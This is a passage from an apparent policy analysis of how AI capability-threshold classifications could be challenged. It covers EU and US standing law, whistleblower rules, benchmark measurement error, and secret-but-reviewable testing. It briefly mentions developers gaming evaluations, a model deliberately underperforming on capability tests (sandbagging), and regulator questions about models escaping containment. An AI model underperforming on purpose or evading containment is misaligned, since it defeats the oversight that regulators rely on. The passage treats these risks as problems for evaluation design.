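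Members of the public have less power to challenge a result. Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but it doesn't cover the duties of model developers. For example, someone can use it to complain about certain chatbots, but not about the developer's failure to evaluate the underlying model.

The scientific panel can address a wrong classification directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for the stricter tier. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that an alert can lead to designation. An alert is therefore the best available way to challenge the classification of a model that was trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations but turns out to be unusually capable.

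*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the procedure for alerts, which need the support of a majority of the panel's members, currently at least 31 of 60. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, and three of them can ask for a public hearing to gather evidence, so an outside researcher with worrying test results can approach them. Getting information from the developer is harder, because a third of the panel must authorise the request and the AI Office can refuse it.

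The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act, and it can close the alert without acting. The regulation doesn't expressly require it to publish the alert or the reasons for its decision. Because the panel's members can't work for AI developers, they are well placed to speak for people who can't challenge a result themselves, but they can't make the Office act.

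The panel is also new, since the Commission appointed its members only in June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel has contributed to the questions the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic about models escaping containment, but mentions no qualified alert.

Campaigners have therefore relied on publicity. In November 2026, three non-profit organisations and their co-signatories told EU leaders in a letter that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

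### Who can sue in the EU's courts?

A developer can sue over a decision addressed to it. Anyone else has to show standing, meaning a close enough connection to the decision to bring a case. The EU treaties require a private applicant to be directly and individually concerned, although direct concern alone is enough to challenge some general rules that take effect without further measures.

Individual concern is the harder condition. Since the *Plaumann* case of 1963, an applicant has had to show that the decision affects them because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. A danger shared by millions therefore gives none of them standing. The Court of Justice applied this rule in 2021, when it rejected a case by families who said the EU's climate targets were too weak to protect them.

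Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the road test for diesel cars that the EU introduced after the Volkswagen scandal, but their case failed because they did not meet the legal requirement of direct concern. EU law limited nitrogen oxides to 80 milligrams per kilometre. To allow for measurement uncertainty in the road test, the Commission multiplied that limit by 2.1, to 168 milligrams, and later by 1.5, to 120 milligrams. The cities, which had restricted traffic to reduce pollution, argued that the Commission had no power to relax the limit.

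The cities won at first (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris*, 2018). The judges thought EU law stopped cities from restricting cars that had passed the road test, so the test reduced the cities' powers and gave them standing to sue. On the substance, they held that the Commission couldn't change an essential part of the law by adding a correction factor. They also found the factor so large that nobody could tell from the road test whether a car met the original limit.

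The Commission had a reasonable answer on the substance. DieselNet's *EU court rejects “excessively high” RDE NOx limits* (2018) argues that an emission limit means little without its test procedure, and that 168 milligrams on the road was harder to achieve than 80 in the laboratory. Carmakers had to improve their exhaust systems to pass the road test. Similarly, an AI threshold of 50 percent on a hard test can be stricter than one of 70 percent on an easy test.

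The EU's highest court never settled that argument. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, and in January 2022 the court found that the cities had no standing. The court's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022) explains that the vehicle law governs which cars companies may sell, not where people may drive them. The cities could still restrict polluting cars, so the road test didn't directly affect their legal position.

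That confirmed a useful power for the cities but left the higher limit in place without a final ruling on whether the limit was lawful. The court's adviser had concluded that the Commission "unlawfully altered the existing emission limits", as Bloomberg's *Capital cities lose last round in EU court fight for cleaner air* (2022) reported. A national government could have challenged the limit without showing that it was specially affected, but the two that appealed sided with the Commission.

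The ruling would be a serious obstacle for anyone who wanted to challenge an AI threshold as too lax. If the Commission raised the compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, a hospital might face a greater risk of cyberattack, but its legal rights and duties would stay the same. The hospital would probably lack standing even if the Commission had exceeded its powers.

Competitors have a better chance. Microsoft's Edge browser met the numerical thresholds of the Digital Markets Act, but the Commission accepted Microsoft's argument that Edge wasn't an important gateway between businesses and users. Opera, which makes a rival browser, challenged that decision in court. It had standing but lost on the substance, because few people used Edge compared with other browsers (General Court of the European Union, *Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

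Opera had standing because it could lose customers as a result of the Commission's decision not to designate Edge. If the Commission had designated Edge, Microsoft would have had to offer Edge users a list of browsers, and Opera would probably have been on it, according to PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026). The Commission objected that Opera had given late and incomplete answers during its investigation. The court replied that third parties have no right to take part unless the Commission asks them, so Opera's limited contribution couldn't be held against it. The judgment came more than two and a half years after the decision, and Opera had to pay the Commission's and Microsoft's costs.

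An AI developer might use this precedent to challenge a decision that took a rival out of the stricter tier, but it would need to show more than rivalry. Lexxion's *Who Can Challenge a Commission Decision Authorising State Aid* explains, for example, that competing with the recipient of a state subsidy isn't enough to challenge it. The developer's case would also be weaker than Opera's, because putting a rival in the stricter tier raises that rival's costs but doesn't send anyone new customers.

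The developer would also have to find out about the decision, which is hard without a public list of systemic-risk models. If officials have never assessed the rival's model, there is no decision to annul. Anyone living in the EU can complain to the European Ombudsman about poor administration, but the Ombudsman's recommendations aren't binding.

### Standing in the United States

If Congress attached duties to a capability threshold, outsiders who sued in federal court would have to prove their own injury and persuade judges to review an agency's failure to act.

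In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court restated the first requirement, that a plaintiff must show an actual or imminent injury that the agency's action caused and that a court can remedy. Doctors who opposed abortion and didn't prescribe the abortion drug mifepristone challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to relax the conditions for prescribing it. They argued that they might have to treat patients with complications. The Court unanimously held that they lacked standing because their predictions were too speculative and federal law already protected them from having to perform abortions against their conscience.

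The medical associations in the case also claimed standing because they had spent money studying the drug and campaigning against the FDA's decisions. The Court held that an organisation can't create standing this way. So an AI safety group couldn't sue just because it had paid to test a model and found it dangerous. A company hit by a cyberattack would have a real injury, but would still need to link it to the agency's decision about that model.

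*Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) creates the second obstacle. Prisoners facing execution asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, which the agency had never approved. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, partly because agencies have limited staff and must choose their cases. Congress can overcome the presumption by telling the agency when it must act. An outsider would therefore have a better case under a statute that reads "the agency shall classify any model that scores above 50 percent" than under one that reads "the agency may classify dangerous models".

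One election case shows that Congress can get around both obstacles. A group that raised or spent more than $1,000 a year to influence federal elections could count as a "political committee", which had to publish its finances. Some voters complained that a pro-Israel lobbying group was one, but the Federal Election Commission disagreed and dismissed their complaint. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let them sue because the law expressly allowed people to challenge such a dismissal, and the voters had lost information that the law might have entitled them to see.

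An AI law could copy this by requiring developers of classified models to publish their test results and by letting complainants sue when an agency refuses to classify a model. But the voters who complained in 1989 were still arguing about the classification nine years later, and an AI model would be obsolete long before then.

### Correcting what an agency publishes

Under the Information Quality Act, which Congress passed in 2000, federal agencies must let affected people request corrections to information the agencies publish. If an agency's report understated a model's hacking ability because of a scoring error, an outside researcher could ask the agency to correct the result, but would have to show that the error affected them.

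The agency might refuse, and courts have offered little help. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a salt industry association and the US Chamber of Commerce challenged official statements that eating less salt lowers blood pressure, and sought the underlying data from a clinical trial. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Act gives outsiders no legal right to the information or to its correctness, so the challengers had no injury to sue over.

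The Act also applies only to information that an agency disseminates to the public, so outsiders couldn't use it to request corrections to scores on the classified federal cyber benchmark, which they never see. Government-wide guidelines exclude documents used only to decide individual cases, and that exclusion might cover a decision to classify one model.

### Enforcement and whistleblowers in California

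Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue a developer for a civil penalty. A resident who believes a company has understated its training compute can send evidence to the Attorney General. The public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but a false compute count doesn't qualify as one.

Employees often have the best evidence. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

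An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. If the employee shows that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without it.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the chip logs might be the first to spot a false count but fall outside that group. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, but an outside evaluator isn't the developer's employee.

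### What LIBOR investors had to prove

Even people with a clear financial interest can struggle to prove that a corrupted measurement harmed them. Suppose a city held $100 million of investments that paid LIBOR and owed $80 million on a loan at LIBOR. If banks' false submissions made the rate 0.1 percentage points too low for three months, the city lost $25,000 on its investments but saved $20,000 on its loan. Its net loss was $5,000, much less than the cost of a lawsuit. The city would have to establish what LIBOR should have been to prove even that loss.

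Investors sued the banks together, but in 2013 a federal judge in New York dismissed their antitrust claims, reasoning that the banks cooperated to set LIBOR and had never competed over it. The Second Circuit revived the claims in 2016, but warned that letting everyone on the losing side of a LIBOR contract collect triple damages could bankrupt 16 of the world's most important financial institutions.

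In 2018 the trial judge allowed a class action for investors who had dealt directly with the LIBOR banks, but refused one for futures traders. The Second Circuit held in 2021 that investors who had bought from other sellers couldn't bring antitrust claims. Barclays, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank and HSBC paid $590 million to settle with investors who had dealt directly with the banks. Compensation therefore depended heavily on whom investors had traded with, although the same false rate had affected them all.

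Victims of a misclassified AI model would have a harder case to prove than the LIBOR investors, who had contracts that used the rate. A hospital whose records were stolen, for example, would have to show that the attacker used a particular model, that a correct test would have put the model in the stricter tier, and that the extra safeguards would have stopped the attack. Suing after the harm is therefore a poor substitute for correcting the classification beforehand.

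### How far should the right to challenge extend?

Wider rights to challenge results could expose omissions that developers have no reason to report, but they could also help companies obstruct their rivals. Delays would matter most if developers needed approval before release, as the proposed MONITOR Act would require. If a court could suspend an approval while it heard a competitor's challenge, the competitor might profit from a six-week delay even if it lost. A small regulator could also spend much of its time answering weak complaints.

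The salt case is another reason for caution. Anyone affected had the right to request corrections, but the plaintiffs were business groups trying to undermine public health advice. Companies can usually pay for more experts and lawyers than the people a rule protects, so a right that looks neutral may mostly help industry.

However, excluding competitors altogether would be a mistake. A rival developer has the money and expertise to notice an implausible compute count, and its evidence can be sound even if it is acting out of self-interest. Regulators could accept the evidence without giving the rival a way to delay a release or see confidential files.

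EU environmental law offers a possible compromise. Environmental groups that meet certain conditions can ask an EU institution to reconsider a decision. The institution must reply with reasons, and the group can challenge the reply in court. An AI law could give independent research groups a similar right to request review of a model's classification, even if the regulator has never assessed the model. A request would have to include specific evidence, such as a repeatable test result. It wouldn't suspend a release or change anyone's duties while officials considered it.

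The court would check whether officials had dealt with the evidence, and would leave technical judgements to them. This would take the regulator some time, but much less than a full lawsuit over every borderline model. It would also give officials a reason to take omissions seriously, because they would have to defend leaving a model out as well as including one.

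## How can a test stay secret and still be open to challenge?

Developers can train on test questions that a regulator publishes, but if the questions are secret, developers can't point out a wrong answer in the marking key, and neither can outside researchers who think the regulator has missed a dangerous model. In their proposal for combining benchmarks, Hobbhahn and colleagues want all the questions to be public if developers have to test their own models, but they would also let the authority use hidden questions to detect cheating.

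*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner of a private benchmark has sole control over access, questions and scoring, and that AI evaluations lack the appeals process found in important human exams. Such a process would be useful even if nobody cheated, because people can reasonably dispute an honest score too.

### The error in an honest score

GPQA-diamond, one of the tests in the proposed basket, has 198 questions. Suppose a model answers 70 percent of them correctly and the legal threshold is 68 percent. A different set of equally hard questions might have suited the model better or worse. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary for this reason. It is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions:

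√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 198) = 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points

A score usually falls within two standard errors of the model's true ability, so the true ability here could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 76 percent. The test therefore can't show that the model is above 68 percent. Reducing the margin of error to two points either way would take about 2,000 questions.

The simple formula can also understate the uncertainty. If several questions concern the same passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong, so those questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that correcting for such groups can make the standard error more than three times as large. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking weren't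 statistically significant.

If the law relied only on the measured score, as the agency could in Norvane's American dispute, the choice of questions would no longer count as a source of error. Only variation between runs would count, and Hobbhahn and colleagues would reduce that by averaging three runs. The rule would be simpler but harder to justify, because the score matters only as evidence of what the model can do outside the test.

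### Who should bear the error?

Engineers face the same problem when they check whether a product meets a limit. The standard guide is *The Role of Measurement Uncertainty in Conformity Assessment* (JCGM, 2012), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, a group of international measurement and standards organisations. The simplest rule is to treat the measured value as exact, but if that value is almost at the limit, the decision has about a 50 percent chance of being wrong.

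The alternative is a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the value at which the tester acts. A common margin is two standard errors. A factory that rejects any part within that distance of the limit has at most a 2.3 percent chance of wrongly accepting any given part, but it will also reject some good ones.

For an AI threshold of 68 percent, two standard errors come to about 6.6 points. The regulator could protect the public by applying the stricter duties from 61.4 percent, or protect developers by applying them only from 74.6 percent. The table gives the chance of misclassifying each of two models, with true abilities of 65 and 71 percent.

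| Margin | Score that triggers the duties | Chance of wrongly including the 65% model | Chance of wrongly leaving out the 71% model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68% | 18% | 18% |
| Protects the public | 61.4% | 86% | Under 1% |
| Protects developers | 74.6% | Under 1% | 86% |

A margin protects one side by shifting the risk of a wrong result to the other, without making the test more accurate. JCGM treats the choice of which side to protect as a business or policy decision. The Commission chose a margin that protected carmakers when it multiplied the diesel emission limit by 2.1 for road tests. A margin that protects the public is easier to defend when the duties are light, such as publishing a report, than when a developer needs permission to release its model.

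JCGM also describes a compromise in which the tester takes the result at face value only if the uncertainty is below an agreed maximum. Under a similar rule, the Commission accepts an estimate of training compute that is accurate to within 30 percent.

Guard bands deal only with random error. JCGM assumes that testers have already corrected known systematic errors and that the property they measure has essentially one true value. A margin of 6.6 points allows for an unlucky set of questions but offers little protection against a developer that lowers its model's score by 20 points.

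### One success or four?

The scoring rule can matter more than the margin. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in groups of four closely related versions.

The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of the prompts right on a single try. All five scored 100 percent when one success in four tries at a group was enough, but they averaged 85.8 percent (ranging from 80.5 to 92.4) when all four tries had to be right. Much of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time will be right four times in a row only about 89 percent of the time.

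If a law set a threshold of 95 percent on this test, all five models would pass under the first two rules and none under the third. The right rule depends on the danger. A model that succeeds at a hacking task in 30 percent of its attempts has a 76 percent chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but a less than 1 percent chance of succeeding in all four. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so a test of dangerous abilities should usually count any success. A test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests should require consistency, because one failure may be all the attacker needs.

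### What a regulator can safely publish

A regulator has little reason to keep the scoring rule, the margin or the number of attempts secret, because a developer could dispute them without seeing any of the questions. The regulator could also publish how it chose the questions. Kelly and colleagues, for example, kept only prompts on which at least one of five existing models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, had made a mistake. Wohnig and colleagues criticise a stricter version of this method, which keeps only questions that all the chosen models fail, because it penalises those models and favours new ones. A developer could make that objection after reading only a description of the method.

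The software that runs the test can usually be open to inspection too. In New Jersey, twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine made by Draeger. Draeger at first refused to release the source code, so experts could only give the machine samples with a known alcohol content and check its readings. In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the Supreme Court of New Jersey acknowledged the logic of this approach, since how a machine works may not matter if its readings are reliably correct. But a reading could be enough to convict someone, so after Draeger joined the case, the court gave the defendants a chance to have the code examined.

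An earlier order from the Supreme Court of New Jersey, *State v. Chun* (2007), set the terms. An independent software company would examine the code at the defendants' expense and report within 90 days on whether it produced reliable results. Draeger could object to the defendants' choice of company, and if the two sides couldn't agree, a retired judge appointed by the court would choose one.

The review found a programming error. If a driver's first two breath samples differed too much, the machine took a third and could then report the wrong final result. Tests with known samples could easily miss this error because it appeared only in that situation. The individual readings were still correct, so the court ordered the state to recalculate the affected results. It otherwise found the machine generally reliable, subject to several conditions, including that the state give the public detailed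 notice of future software changes and that each report show which version of the software produced it.

The Alcotest also had a margin in the driver's favour. It reported the lowest of four readings and dropped the third decimal place, so 0.079 percent became 0.07, below the legal limit of 0.08.

The same approach would suit the software that gives an AI model its tasks and marks its answers. It might have exposed the different token limits in Norvane's American dispute. But such a review can be slow and narrow, as *Chun* was. The court took up the case in December 2005 and decided it in March 2008, which is longer than FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted as a useful test. Even if the program is sound, people may still use the machine improperly. Another case in 2018, summarised by New Jersey Courts, concerned the Alcotest's calibration. *Chun* covered only the old machine, so the state had to return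 to court when a new model replaced it, as the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham* records.

The questions and answers are harder to disclose. A driver who reads the Alcotest's code still has the same amount of alcohol in their blood, but a developer that reads the test questions can retrain its model. A regulator has four main ways to let someone check a result without publishing questions it still uses:

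| Remedy | What it can reveal or correct | What it leaves unprotected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside experts see the questions | Wrong or ambiguous answers | Developers that can't afford experts, and secrecy if an expert leaks |
| A third party runs a sealed test | Tampering by the developer or the regulator | Everyone, if the third party makes a mistake |
| The regulator publishes retired questions | Errors that anyone can spot | Developers classified before publication |
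| An independent tester uses fresh questions | Bad luck, or errors in the first set | Anyone harmed by a flaw that both tests share |

### Disclosure to outside experts

The US Supreme Court considered the first of these remedies in *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), reproduced by FindLaw. In 1971 ten employees at a Michigan power plant applied for six jobs maintaining instruments. All ten scored below the pass mark of 10.3 on an aptitude test, and the company hired people from outside their bargaining unit instead. Their union wanted to see the questions, the answer sheets and each employee's score.

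The company gave the union the scoring procedure, sample questions, studies of the test's validity and the scores without names. It also offered to show the questions and answer sheets to a psychologist chosen by the union, but the union refused. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, ordered the company to hand everything to the union, which would have to keep the questions secret and return them later.

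The Supreme Court ruled against the Board. By five votes to four, it held that the order didn't adequately protect the questions, partly because a court might not have been able to punish the union for breaking the restrictions. A separate six-to-three majority let the company withhold the named scores unless the employees agreed to release them. The case then returned to the Sixth Circuit, which refused to enforce those parts of the Board's order (*National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company*, 1979).

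Justice Byron White objected in dissent that the cost of hiring a psychologist might discourage a union from asking for the questions. He also thought the arrangement would give an outsider too large a role in disputes that Congress had left to unions. The cost would matter less to a leading AI developer, but it could stop a small developer or a non-profit research group from checking a result.

According to a U.S. Supreme Court transcript, the company's lawyer conceded that a "very suspect" test should go to a psychologist of the union's choice. As a general rule, that would be circular, because a challenger may need to see the questions to show that the test is suspect.

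The union still won a partial victory without getting the questions. An arbitrator found the test valid but concluded from the company's statistics that the pass mark was too high. He ordered the company to consider the other qualifications of anyone who had scored between 9.3 and 10.3. Three applicants had scored in that range, and one got a promotion. An AI regulator could similarly look at other evidence before deciding what to do about a score near a threshold.

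### What the EU allows

The European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 also relies on outside experts. Under Article 8, a developer can see the file only in proceedings that could lead to a fine, and only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. The developer itself gets the documents mentioned in those findings, with confidential parts removed. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the documents on the file unredacted.

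These advisers can't be the developer's employees. They must not share what they read with anyone who hasn't signed the terms of disclosure, and may use it only in the same proceedings or related ones. The Commission can make them read the documents at its own premises. Because the terms bind each adviser, they address part of the Supreme Court's concern in *Detroit Edison*, although Article 8 doesn't set a penalty for breaking them.

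An outside biologist could therefore find a wrong answer in the marking key, but couldn't show the question to the engineers who know why the model answered as it did. Within a week of getting access, the advisers can ask for a version the developer may see, or for more experts to join them. The Commission will agree only in exceptional cases, when doing so is indispensable to the developer's right to be heard.

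The experts might not see the test questions. Article 8(4) lets the Commission withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, if disclosing it would harm the supplier more than it would help the defence. Article 8(5) excludes the Commission's internal documents. If an outside institute supplied the test, the questions would probably be on the file and open to the experts. If the AI Office wrote them itself, the Commission could argue that they are internal. The developer would reply that it can't defend itself against a score without seeing the evidence behind it. No court is known to have settled the point.

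In a dispute about classification alone, the developer has only its Charter right to see the file, which also allows for confidentiality.

### Sealed tests and missing logs

When a regulator tests a model on the developer's servers, the questions pass through the developer's systems. Article 2(3) of the regulation therefore lets the Commission require the developer to disable any logging that could record the test, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This stops the developer from collecting the questions and training on them, but leaves it without its own record of the test. If a server fault cut off 20 answers, the Commission might have the only evidence, and Article 2 doesn't require the Commission to keep a log.

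The Commission could keep a test secret but open to challenge by having an independent body hold a sealed log, which outside experts could open in a dispute. When the Commission buys ordinary access without identifying itself, it can't use Article 2(3) to request that logging be disabled, because the request would reveal the test.

Wohnig and colleagues would go further and run every model in the same sealed environment, with a tamper-proof record of each question and answer. The testers would first publish a hash of the questions and answers, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Anyone who later saw the questions and answers could recalculate the hash to confirm that they were the originals. This check can show that nobody changed a question after the test, but not whether the question was well designed.

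Testing in a sealed environment also requires a copy of the model, which a developer may be reluctant to hand over. Wohnig and colleagues want a wide network of contributors to write and check the questions. That could work for mathematics, but if the questions were about biological weapons, more people could leak something dangerous.

### Publishing retired questions

Wohnig and colleagues would also retire a fixed share of the questions in every round. Researchers could then study those questions, which would no longer count toward official scores. Of the four remedies, this is the most useful to outsiders, who have no access to the file under Article 8 and may not be able to pay for experts.

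Publishing retired test questions may come too late to help a developer that wants to go to court. If the regulator retired a fifth of its questions every six months, publishing them all would take two and a half years, but a developer has little more than two months to challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

The regulator could publish a sample straight away. Kelly and colleagues released about 20 percent of their prompts and kept the rest private. But if three answers in a 198-question marking key are wrong, as in Norvane's European dispute, a random sample of 40 questions has only about an even chance of including any of them. A sample with no errors would therefore be weak evidence that the whole test is sound.

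### Testing again on fresh questions

A retest doesn't require the regulator to disclose anything. An independent tester gives the same stored model a new set of questions, so an error in the first answer key no longer matters. The new questions have to be as hard as the first set, which the tester can check by giving both sets to a reference model.

The rule for combining the results needs care because it affects how often a model wrongly scores below the threshold. Suppose a model's true ability is 71 percent and the threshold is 68. The model has an 18 percent chance of scoring below 68 on one test. That chance rises to 33 percent if the developer can demand a second test and keep the lower score, but falls to 10 percent if the regulator averages the two scores.

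Hobbhahn and colleagues propose the opposite rule, under which the authority's score counts if it is substantially better than the developer's with the same method. That makes sense when the developer may not have tried hard enough, because a model rarely gets a high score on a difficult test by accident. But if officials can repeat the test until the model crosses the threshold, they too will eventually benefit from luck, so the law should fix the number of retests in advance.

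A second test won't correct an unsuitable scoring rule or a fault in software that both tests use, and it won't expose a model that deliberately underperforms both times. It also uses up questions that may have taken experts weeks to write. A regulator could use up fewer questions by offering retests only when the first score is within two standard errors of the threshold.

For tests of the most dangerous abilities, many challengers may have no remedy except a retest. A good test question about making a pathogen could help someone make one, so the regulator might never be able to publish it, even after retiring it. Few outside experts would be allowed to read the question, and the developer might not be able to hire any of them.
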